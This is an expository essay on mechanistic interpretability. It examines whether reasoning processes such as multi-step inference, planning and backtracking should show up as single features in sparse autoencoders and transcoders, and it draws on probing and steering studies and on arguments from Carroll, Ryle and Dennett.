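# Should Abstract Cognitive Processes Be Expected to Appear as Single Sparse Features?

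## How sparse dictionaries describe what a network is doing

Sparse dictionary methods describe the internal activity of an artificial neural network as a short list of parts, each of which a person may be able to name. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to neuroscientists who proposed that brains represent information sparsely, and to engineers who wrote a signal as the sum of a few entries from a large catalogue. In large language models, researchers have used these methods to find parts that stand for a city, a language, a famous person or a bug in code.

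Language models also carry out processes that take several steps, such as combining two facts to reach a third, planning ahead, or backtracking, which means giving up on an approach and returning to an earlier point. Whether such a process should appear in the list as one more named part depends a good deal on how researchers make the list and what can go into it.

### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A model with fifty layers produces about five thousand activations for a passage of a hundred tokens, and in a large model each activation can contain thousands of numbers.

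Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so what the network has computed about a name early in a sentence is available at a later pronoun. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately. It has many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the activation and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and the MLP then combines the results. The function is commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

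The attention and MLP parts of a layer each add their output to the activation they receive instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It consists of the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The attention and MLP parts do all the computing, and the activations between them hold the results.

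Early attempts to find meaning in single neurons were discouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Directions and superposition

Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. A neuron is one axis of a space of activations, while a direction can be any weighted combination of axes. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes each property of its input, such as "text in French", as a direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present:

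x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction and each f is a strength. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover this sum. A feature is one unit of the dictionary, and consists of a direction and its strength on each input.

The hypothesis has some empirical support. In some older systems, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives an argument based on how networks work. A layer starts by taking weighted sums, so if a property has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it up in a single step. A property stored in a more tangled form would take several layers to extract. The property doesn't have to be simple. A network may need a lot of nonlinear computation to work out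 that a compliment is sarcastic, but it can still represent the result as one direction.

However, a thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and text surely has more than a thousand properties worth tracking. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. High-dimensional spaces allow this with little overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature also shifts the reading along any direction that overlaps with its own. This interference stays small if most features are inactive most of the time.

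Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five properties into two dimensions, and found that the networks could store more than two when the properties were often absent. When the properties were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This experiment tested storage, and computing with features packed so tightly makes further demands on a network.

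### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of this kind, the task is to recover the parts from the sums without knowing the parts in advance. Researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to do this using many activations from the model they want to study.

It handles one activation at a time. First comes the encoder. For every feature in the dictionary it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds an offset, and applies ReLU, so that any feature whose total comes out negative gets a strength of exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to make this quantity small:

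loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation x and the rebuilt one x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The formula assumes directions of length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. The researcher chooses λ, which controls how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few strengths, setting the rest to zero.

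Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work through by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Suppose the features stand for French text, computer code and verse, and their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the encoder uses these same directions, with no offsets. A passage that is French at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0), and the encoder's three sums are 2, −1 and −1. The negative numbers are interference. ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves only French, at 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), the original activation. Because the reconstruction is exact, the loss is only the penalty, 2λ.

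If the input also contains code at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the sums become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE's list then has French at 1.5 and no code, with a squared error of 0.75. If all three properties are present in equal measure, their directions cancel to (0, 0). An input with none of the properties has the same activation, so no method could tell the two inputs apart. The arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together.

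The same example shows why the penalty is needed. Since the three directions cancel, raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. French at 2 fits (2, 0) perfectly, but so does French at 3 with code at 1 and verse at 1. Reconstruction error is the same for both descriptions, but the penalty is lower for the first, at 2λ rather than 5λ. Researchers therefore build in the assumption that only a few things are present at once, and the accuracy of the list depends on how well that assumption holds.

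A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the features match anything in the network. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as a count of the model's features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every data point, which would be very sparse but of little use. A common check is to replace the real activation with the rebuilt one during a run and measure how much worse the model performs.

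### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not how the next layer transforms it. A transcoder partly fills this gap. It has the same encoder, sparsity rule and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it learns a sparse approximation of the layer's computation. Each feature has one direction in the layer's input, which determines when the feature is active, and another that it adds to the layer's output.

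Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together compute something. The direct effect of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a number that is the same for every text. This number measures how well the earlier feature's output direction lines up with the later feature's input direction. With SAEs, the connection between two features changes from input to input because of the MLP's nonlinearity. From the weights alone, they could tell that one feature in the small model GPT-2 responds to endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and so mostly to Polish surnames.

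A later test gives some reason to trust transcoder features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the methods on a network whose true MLP components are known by construction, and the transcoder's directions matched the true ones about 53% better than the SAE's did. But the fixed connections are part of the transcoder, and they describe the model only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately. Even a perfect transcoder feature describes only one step in one layer, in which a particular input pattern causes a particular output to be added.

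Researchers now dispute whether sparse dictionaries are necessary at all. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in 13 openly available transcoders, a substantial share of the active features in late layers nearly duplicate single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the famous case for superposition, an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and that ordinary design faults explain most of the muddle in that model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that in at most about 1% of sampled cases, what neurons add to the residual stream reflects two unrelated concepts at once. If these papers are right, learned dictionaries matter less than people thought in 2023. The puzzle about processes would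 apply to neurons almost unchanged, since a neuron's contribution is also one direction with one strength.

### Naming features and testing the names

Training produces directions and strengths without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and identify what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the top 20 text excerpts for each feature. For a few features, they also had the language model Claude 3 Opus score how well about a thousand active examples matched the proposed label. The strongest examples matched well, but weaker ones matched less closely. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was faintly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to measure whether a feature is active every time its property is present.

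A label is thus a hypothesis about which texts go with a feature, and it gives little evidence of what the feature does in the network. To find that out, researchers intervene while the network runs. Steering means adding a direction to the activations and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. To steer with a dictionary feature, researchers choose a new strength for it, subtract the old strength, multiply the difference by the feature's direction and add the result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes this procedure for transcoders, where the result is added to the MLP's output. Suppression removes the feature's contribution by setting its strength to zero.

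Suppressing a feature tests whether a particular output depended on it, while steering shows what the feature can cause, often at strengths that never occur naturally. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, but it provides fairly little evidence about what the feature contributes to an ordinary sentence.

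### The 2023 and 2024 dictionaries

Much of the optimism about these methods goes back to two projects at Anthropic. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a toy transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. Many of the features had clear meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The researchers left open whether a network is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

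Researchers had worried that sparse dictionaries might not scale to large models. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Coverage was incomplete, however. Sonnet could name every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

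Some features drew attention because they were so abstract. The bridge feature was active on text in several languages and on photographs, although the SAE had trained on text alone. Another feature was active on errors in computer code, including a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Steering it upwards on correct code made the model produce a false error message, and steering it downwards on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

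A third feature came even closer to an operation. It was active on the name of a function that added numbers, even if the function did so only by calling another one, and inactive if the function multiplied them. When the researchers forced the feature on in code that involved no addition, the model responded as if the code specified addition.

If training produces a feature for "a mistake in this code" without anyone asking for it, it is natural to look for "planning" or "backtracking" features too. Templeton and colleagues were careful about such inferences, and pointed out that knowing about lies is different from lying. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from the wider, long-term aim of taking networks apart completely towards research with nearer uses in safety.

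Anthropic's team still uses features to examine transcripts of worrying behaviour. A preliminary experiment in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that the features that stand out depend heavily on the dictionary's input. In the experiment, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features in an ordinary SAE, which works on one token position at a time, concerned digits and arithmetic. In a second SAE, trained on the average of all the activations in a turn of conversation, the most active feature was for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Averaging brought out a fact about the whole answer, but not the faulty steps that led to it.

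Those steps take place between activations. By the time the code-error feature is active in the middle layer, earlier layers have already found the error, and the feature represents the result. Forcing the addition feature on can make the model treat a piece of code as a sum, but the model still has to do the addition somewhere. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the general point that activations result from a network's mechanisms, so decomposing activations does not directly give the mechanisms. A dictionary lists what is present in an activation, which leaves open what it would mean for it to list something the network does.

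## Six things "a feature for reasoning" could mean

Researchers who report a feature for reasoning could mean that it is active on logic textbooks, that it makes a model work in steps, or that it carries out the inference itself. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. A small problem helps to keep them apart:

A = 1 + B, B = 5 + 2; A = ?

A person would probably work out that B is 7 and then add 1 to get 8. A language model can do the calculation internally and give the answer straight away, or it can write out its steps first, which is called a chain of thought.

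### Six claims about one calculation

A topic feature responds to text about reasoning, such as a page from a logic textbook, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text about the bridge. It may not help the model solve the problem above, which doesn't mention reasoning.

A cue feature responds to words or phrasing that tend to accompany reasoning, such as "therefore" or "wait". It is easy to mistake one for a feature that tracks reasoning itself, because researchers often search for reasoning features by comparing activity on written-out reasoning and other text, which also differ in vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) check for this by inserting the words into text that contains no reasoning and by paraphrasing reasoning so that the feature no longer activates. No feature they examined passed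 every test.

A mode feature starts or sustains a way of working, such as reasoning step by step. It should be active both on this problem and on a puzzle about train timetables, because it carries no information about either. It may be active only briefly. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes features that peak early in an answer and then fade. Steering at the first generated token alone was enough to start step-by-step reasoning.

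An intermediate-result feature represents something the model has worked out partway through a problem, in this case that B is 7. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) calls such a representation a "bridge state", which the model must compute in one step and then use to complete the next. Both the computation and the use need testing, since a network can hold a value that it never uses.

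An operation code is a direction that tells the rest of the network which operation to apply, in this case addition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compare this role to a pointer in a computer program, which refers to a value stored elsewhere. They found that features associated with copying and rule-following had scattered effects on the output. An operation code should also have scattered effects, because "add" should favour 7 on one problem and 9 on the next. But they selected features active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and a mode feature could meet that condition too.

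The remaining claim is that the feature is the execution itself, the transformation that turns 5 and 2 into 7. Few researchers would say this outright, but the phrase "the backtracking feature" is easily read this way.

Applied to the problem above, the claims predict different things:

| Claim | When the feature is active | Steering | Suppression | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic feature | On discussions of reasoning, in any wording | The model talks about reasoning | The model discusses reasoning less well but still answers 8 | Suppression spoils answers to problems that don't mention reasoning |
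| Cue feature | On words such as "therefore", even in a recipe | The model writes more of these words, with no better answers | The model writes fewer of them, with the same answers | The feature ignores the words in unrelated text and stays active when a paraphrase drops them |
| Mode feature | When the model begins or continues to work in steps, on any problem | The model works in steps although the prompt asks for a bare answer, and does better where steps help | The model answers at once, or writes steps that no longer help | Steering changes the style or length of the text but not how well the model solves problems |
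| Intermediate-result feature | Whenever B comes out as 7, from any sum, before the answer appears | Putting "3" in place of "7" changes the answer to 4 | The model loses the answer, unless it has another route to it | The answer stays at 8 after the swap |
| Operation code | Whenever B's equation calls for addition, with any numbers | Putting "subtract" in place of "add" makes B 3, or 4 if the equation is 6 + 2 | The model still has the numbers but combines them wrongly | Steering favours the same answer whatever the numbers |
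| Execution | Whenever the model adds | The right sum appears for any pair of numbers, though no other part does any adding | Addition fails although the numbers and the operation code are intact | Other parts have to produce the different sums |

Suppression doesn't separate these claims well, because suppressing a mode feature, an intermediate result or an operation code could each make the model lose the right answer. Swaps are more informative because each should produce a particular wrong answer, but testing them on one problem isn't enough, since two different swaps can produce the same one. If B = 5 + 2, replacing 7 with 3 gives a final answer of 4, but so does subtracting in B's equation, because 5 − 2 is also 3. If B = 6 + 2, putting in 3 still gives 4, while subtracting gives 5.

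A refuting observation also counts against only one feature. Even if researchers find no clean feature, the model may still have the internal variable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset.

### In the head and on the page

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers that produces one new token. When a model answers "8" straight away, it has to finish the whole calculation before producing that token, so any steps must follow one another through the layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models that answer questions with a chain of up to four relations by looking up each linking entity in turn, layer by layer. A dictionary trained on one layer would show how far the model had got by that layer.

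When the model writes out its steps, the process extends over many passes, and the text carries results from one to the next. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how each step collapses into a token, which the model reads back as ordinary text, and argues that the model discards whatever else the activation represented. That claim seems slightly too strong, because attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying the activation at a single token of a written chain into another run of the model. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), such transplants can recover the right answer even when the written chain ends in a wrong one.

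Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied problems like the one above in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from an activation. They trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probes predicted B correctly about half the time and A 18% of the time. While it was writing the steps, both figures rose above 97%. Eight other models gave similar results. When a problem included an extra equation that the answer didn't depend on, probes for that equation's result never exceeded 44% accuracy, so the model may not have computed it.

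On this evidence, a "B is 7" feature should appear shortly before the model writes "B = 7". It is less clear what happens when the model answers directly, partly because probes are hard to interpret. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed in a single token and found that even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence could be detected at the end of the prompt. A probe that seems to detect B may therefore be detecting the 5 and the 2 in the prompt.

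Merin got around this by intervening. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of such problems. For pairs that it solved correctly, Merin copied activations from one problem into the other at every layer, at all five positions between B's equation and the token before the answer. If the model had worked out B and carried it forward on its own, the answer should have changed to the one implied by the other problem's B. This happened in at most 0.3% of pairs. Copying activations at the position of a digit in B's equation instead changed the answer as predicted in at least 88% of pairs. The digit positions stopped mattering only after layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to put the answer together late and from the original numbers. It may even have memorised the answer for each combination of three digits. In a further test on pairs whose answers differed, about 8% of the answers changed,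 which doesn't rule out a weak early result of some kind.

If this is right, a calculation that takes a person two steps may take the model one, and the model may have no feature for the intermediate result, B. It would still have a feature for B when it writes out the calculation, if only because it has to write B down.

The result doesn't extend to every two-step question. Merin also asked the same model for the capital of a given city's country. Here the model did represent the country at the city's last token, though it never wrote it. Swapping in another country there changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the end of the prompt, the country was readable at least 92% of the time from layer 12 on, but swapping it had no effect. Through layer 20, replacing the entire activation there also had no effect, so the model was evidently not using that copy. A test of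 an intermediate-result feature therefore has to specify where the model is supposed to use it and include evidence that something at that position matters.

Claims about planning and backtracking need the same care about time scale. When a model backtracks in its output, it may write a mistake, detect it some tokens later, write "wait" and then go back. Different activations represent different parts of this process, and the text itself records some of it. A feature active at "wait" might be important to the process, but it is active for only a small part of it.

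### Reading reasoning and doing it

Researchers often look for reasoning features by giving a model text that already contains reasoning. The model may read this text without doing any reasoning itself. Suppose the prompt contains a pupil's solution, "B = 7, so A = 8". A feature for 7 could be active on the token "7" only because the model has just read that number. If the feature is active on the equals sign before the 7, it can't be copying the number from the pupil's line, because the model hasn't read it yet.

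Who wrote the text matters less than it might seem. In an ordinary transformer, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a model reading back its own solution after the same prompt has the same activations as when it wrote it. Because the model predicts the next token as it reads, it can also have to work out the next step when following somebody else's argument. Changing the pupil's line to "B = 9" is a better test. A feature that only tracks what the text claims should reflect the 9, while one that takes part in the calculation should still indicate 7 at the equals sign.

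The definition Ma and colleagues use doesn't draw this distinction. They require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on text that involves reasoning, to stay inactive on words like "therefore" in other text, and to survive paraphrase. A feature that detects reasoning in other people's writing could meet all three conditions without helping the model to reason. The definition could also exclude a feature that the model uses only when it calculates without writing out the steps, because the text would contain no reasoning. This is less of a problem for the experiment by He and colleagues, who steer at the first generated token, when there is no written reasoning for the model to read.

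### Some hard cases

A program that repeats an instruction often keeps a loop counter, a number that increases with each repetition. If a model reads such a program and predicts what it will print, a feature for "the counter is now 3" is an ordinary intermediate-result feature. But the model might also count how many times it has repeated some internal operation of its own. A feature for that count would be an intermediate result too, if changing 2 to 3 made the model's procedure stop one repetition early. Researchers would have trouble recognising this feature because it might correspond to nothing in the text, and the inputs that activated it most would look random. The count would also have to move from one layer to the next as it advanced within a pass, because each layer of an ordinary transformer runs only once per pass.

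A progress variable such as "third step of five" could fit several of the claims. It may be a cue feature that responds to the label "Step 3", and if so it should stop activating when the labels are removed. If it stays active, it may be a count of the steps so far, which is an intermediate result that tracks progress rather than a value in the calculation. Steering it from three to five should then make the model finish. If the model writes "Step 5" but continues as before, the feature controls the numbering and little else. The "of five" part needs a separate test, because the model can't represent it unless it has already determined how many steps there will be.

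A supposed "stop and check" signal might be only a cue feature. Ma and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature that mainly detects the word "wait". It could separate reasoning from other text very well, and steering it could make the model write "wait" more often, but neither result would show that the feature represents reflection or backtracking. Planting a mistake in the chain, such as "B = 8", would help test this. Steering a real checking signal should make the model correct the mistake more often, and should leave the answer alone when the chain has no mistakes. But a feature that only produces the word "wait" could also pass this test, because the model reads its own output and the word could prompt a genuine check. To find out, researchers could insert "wait" by hand without steering, and also steer while deleting the word whenever it appears. If only the word matters,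 inserting it should be enough to produce the checks, and steering with the word deleted should produce none.

A feature could also be both cue and mode. It might respond to "think carefully" in a prompt and also start the model working in steps. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give some reason to think such combinations are uncommon. They distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the tokens that activate them, from output features, which make the model more likely to write particular tokens. In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, few features scored high on both measures. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. However, the output score measures only whether steering promotes the particular tokens that the feature's direction favours, and a mode feature might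 have its effect without favouring any. Many features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and mode features could be among them.

I see no conflict in giving such a feature both names, since the claims describe roles and a feature can have more than one.

Each role still needs its own test. Steering on a prompt that doesn't contain the phrase tests the mode role, and inserting the phrase into a text that requires no reasoning tests the cue role.

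### Why execution differs in kind

A feature's direction is fixed, so only its strength can vary between inputs. Suppose a feature does the model's adding, and compare 5 + 2 with 6 + 3. If its strength is the same in both cases, it contributes the same thing to both, so some other part of the network must make one sum 7 and the other 9. The feature is then at most a gate that allows the adding to happen. If its strength instead tracks the sum, it represents the result, and the adding happened in the computation that set its strength.

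Suppressing a feature doesn't show whether it performs a computation or only gates it. If a hundred units do the adding and all of them depend on one gate, closing the gate stops addition as completely as removing the hundred units would. The same distinction applies to longer processes. A single activation value at one layer and position could start a search or record that it has finished, but it doesn't contain the steps in between.

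The best reply is that arriving at the strength is itself a computation. Some processes need nothing more than the weighted sum and ReLU of one neuron or transcoder feature. (This doesn't rescue an ordinary SAE feature, because the SAE's encoder is the researcher's tool and the model never runs it.) Suppose a and b are each 1 if some property is present and 0 if it is absent. Then a single unit can work out whether both are present:

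ReLU(a + b − 1)

This gives 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. It would be perverse to deny that the unit carries out the operation "both".

A single unit cannot do the slightly harder task of detecting when exactly one of the two is present. Its total before ReLU is a weighted sum plus an offset, so the totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the unit to be correct, the first two totals would have to be positive and the other two zero or less, which is impossible if the sums are equal. Two units can do it together, as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

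Whether addition is simple enough depends on how the network stores numbers. If it stored each one as a length along a direction, a single weighted sum could add 5 and 2. It could include the 1 as well, and the whole problem would fit into one unit with no separate value for B. But Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalized helix, a curve that winds around as it moves forward. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. Combining two positions around a circle involves products:

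cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A single ReLU unit can't multiply two varying inputs in general, and it outputs only one number, while a position on a helix takes several to specify. A network could instead memorise its sums, with one unit for 5 + 2 and another for 5 + 3. Each unit would execute one entry of an addition table, and a table for all pairs of single digits could need a hundred units.

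A single unit can carry out a whole process only if one activation contains everything the process needs, one weighted sum and one threshold determine the outcome, and the outcome is one number along one direction. A process in which a later step depends on an earlier decision usually fails these conditions, although a single unit may still carry out one of its steps.

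## Must whatever a system does be represented inside it?

A single feature can rarely carry out a process of several steps, but one might still expect each process to have its own feature, on the assumption that a network can only act on what it represents. A network that plans would then have to represent planning somewhere. Philosophers summarize this assumption as "no computation without representation". In interpretability, it supports the strong feature hypothesis, the view that features can describe a network's whole computation, with each feature having one understandable meaning.

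Lewis Smith, then working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, described this view in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) in order to argue against it. Smith wasn't sure how many researchers would defend it if someone spelled it out, but some of their plans seem to depend on it, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each one is safe.

### The case for a complete dictionary

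The argument has four premises:

1. A network represents every variable it computes with.
2. It represents each of these variables as a direction in activation space.
3. Each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without studying the rest of the network.
4. A large enough sparse dictionary will find all the directions.

If all four are true, the dictionary describes the whole computation. Planning and inference are part of the computation, so they should be in the dictionary.

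Smith distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the second premise. In the weak version, some or many of the properties a network uses are represented as directions, and features like the one for code errors are good evidence for that. The strong version extends this to all or the vast majority of those properties. Even a long list of features like that one supports the strong version much less, because researchers found them with a method that can only find directions. The third premise is a separate claim, because a network could do all its computing with directions that nobody could make sense of.

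For processes, the best version of the argument starts from the fact that a trained network's weights don't change while it runs. If its later layers work through one problem in steps and answer another immediately, the difference must come from the activations those layers receive, so the activations must contain something that distinguishes the two cases.

Now suppose that the outputs of a hundred later neurons all depend on which case applies. Each neuron can read a direction with almost no extra computation, but a more complicated signal takes extra units to read. For example, detecting that exactly one of two properties is present takes two units. Giving each of the hundred neurons its own copy of this calculation would take two hundred extra units, whereas two are enough if they write the result along one direction that all the neurons can read. A network has a limited number of units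 and many uses for them, so training should tend to favour the arrangement that uses fewer.

This is a good reason to expect directions for signals that many parts share, and "work in steps" could be one of them. But it assumes that all these parts need the same signal. Problems differ in many ways, such as their wording and the numbers in them. A hundred neurons could each respond to a different one of these cues and together make the network work in steps, without anything in the activations representing "work in steps". Smith gives the example of the many animals that act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness (roughly, the spread of their genes), but do so through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere.

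Even a shared signal is only a signal, and the hundred neurons still have to do the work.

The fourth premise also has problems. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough dictionary might learn nine features, one for each combination such as "red circle", instead of the six directions the model uses. The nine-feature dictionary would be a worse description because it would not show that colour and shape vary independently.

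*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about treating an activation as a "bag of features". Most computer programs use data structures far more complex than a bag, and programs that treat memory as just a set of bits are notoriously hard to read. You can't tell from a bag containing "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" which shape is red. Similarly, a bag of a plan's steps doesn't include their order.

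Adding features for order and combination to a dictionary might solve these problems. The objection to the first premise, which predates computers, is harder to answer.

### A rule that needs another rule

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Carroll, 1895), the two characters discuss a short piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
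- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force the conclusion by logic. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, as long as Achilles writes it down as a further premise, C. But the Tortoise can still accept A, B and C and not accept Z. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he has to add E. Months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

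Nothing is wrong with the premises that Achilles adds. They are just more premises, and somebody still has to draw the conclusion.

The same thing happens in a network small enough to write down. If a and b stand for A and B, the output of the unit for "both", ReLU(a + b − 1), can stand for Z. The unit draws the inference although nothing in its input stands for the rule C. A designer could add C as a third input:

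ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

This unit outputs 1 only if C is present too. But the weights and the offset lead from the three inputs to Z, and no input represents them. The same is true if we add D, which gives ReLU(a + b + c + d − 3). However many rules the designer represents, the network still takes the last step using arithmetic that it doesn't represent.

However, the extra input lets the network switch the rule off. When c is 0, the unit no longer infers Z from A and B. A direction that stands for the rule is therefore much more useful in a network that must follow the rule on some inputs and ignore it on others than in one that always follows it.

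### Ryle on knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle turned Carroll's puzzle into a general argument about intelligence. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he attacked the doctrine that doing something intelligently means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it.

Ryle's main argument is that considering a rule is something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently always required first considering another rule, no intelligent act could begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody has any money.

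A second regress concerns the gap between considering a rule and acting on it. Something has to bridge the gap, and according to the doctrine it can be neither more considering nor the action itself. The bridge would need one part that considers the rule, another that acts on it, and a third that connects the two.

Ryle also asks what a clever chess player knows that a stupid one doesn't. The clever player could tell the stupid player every rule and tactical maxim. The stupid player might be able to recite them all and still play stupidly, because the right maxim didn't come to mind when needed or he couldn't see how to apply it. Ryle writes of someone who reasons well that "the rules are the rails of his thinking, not extra termini of it."

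Another of Ryle's comparisons applies to mode features. A tidy room doesn't need an extra piece of furniture to make it tidy, and doing a job efficiently doesn't require more moves than doing it badly. Similarly, "reasoning carefully" could describe the way many parts of a network work, without being the job of any one part. The experiments on steering models into step-by-step reasoning suggest that a network can have a switch for a way of working, which is consistent with Ryle's point that it doesn't need one.

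This argument only partly applies to networks, because Ryle was writing about people and their acts of considering propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that restating the dispute in terms of mental representations begs the question against Ryle. Ryle also rejected the suggestion that skilled players know the maxims implicitly, calling it a "shuffle."

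The main regress also depends on the idea that considering a rule takes the same kind of intelligence that considering rules is supposed to explain. A computer can look up an entry in a table without any intelligence, so a mechanical version of the regress can stop there. Only Carroll's point still applies to machines, because something has to apply the entry once the machine has found it. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, draws a similarly modest conclusion from the example of written instructions that call for a screwdriver. Using the instructions is itself a skill, so at least some skills must work without instructions.

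### Following a rule without storing it

Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982) distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation. In Spitzer's account of the distinction (*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), a system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical item that stands for that thing and that the system can use. It represents something implicitly if that thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is built into the way the system works.

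Dennett's example of the tacit kind is a pocket calculator. Engineers designed its circuits to behave in accordance with arithmetic, so it answers 2 + 2 with 4 without looking up a rule. Dennett says it does explicitly represent the question, the answer and "a variety of interim results". If language models are like the calculator, a dictionary should find features for intermediate results but none for the process of adding.

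Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that looks up its answers in a stored table with explicit entries. The two machines could give the same answer to every question, so nobody could tell them apart from the answers alone.

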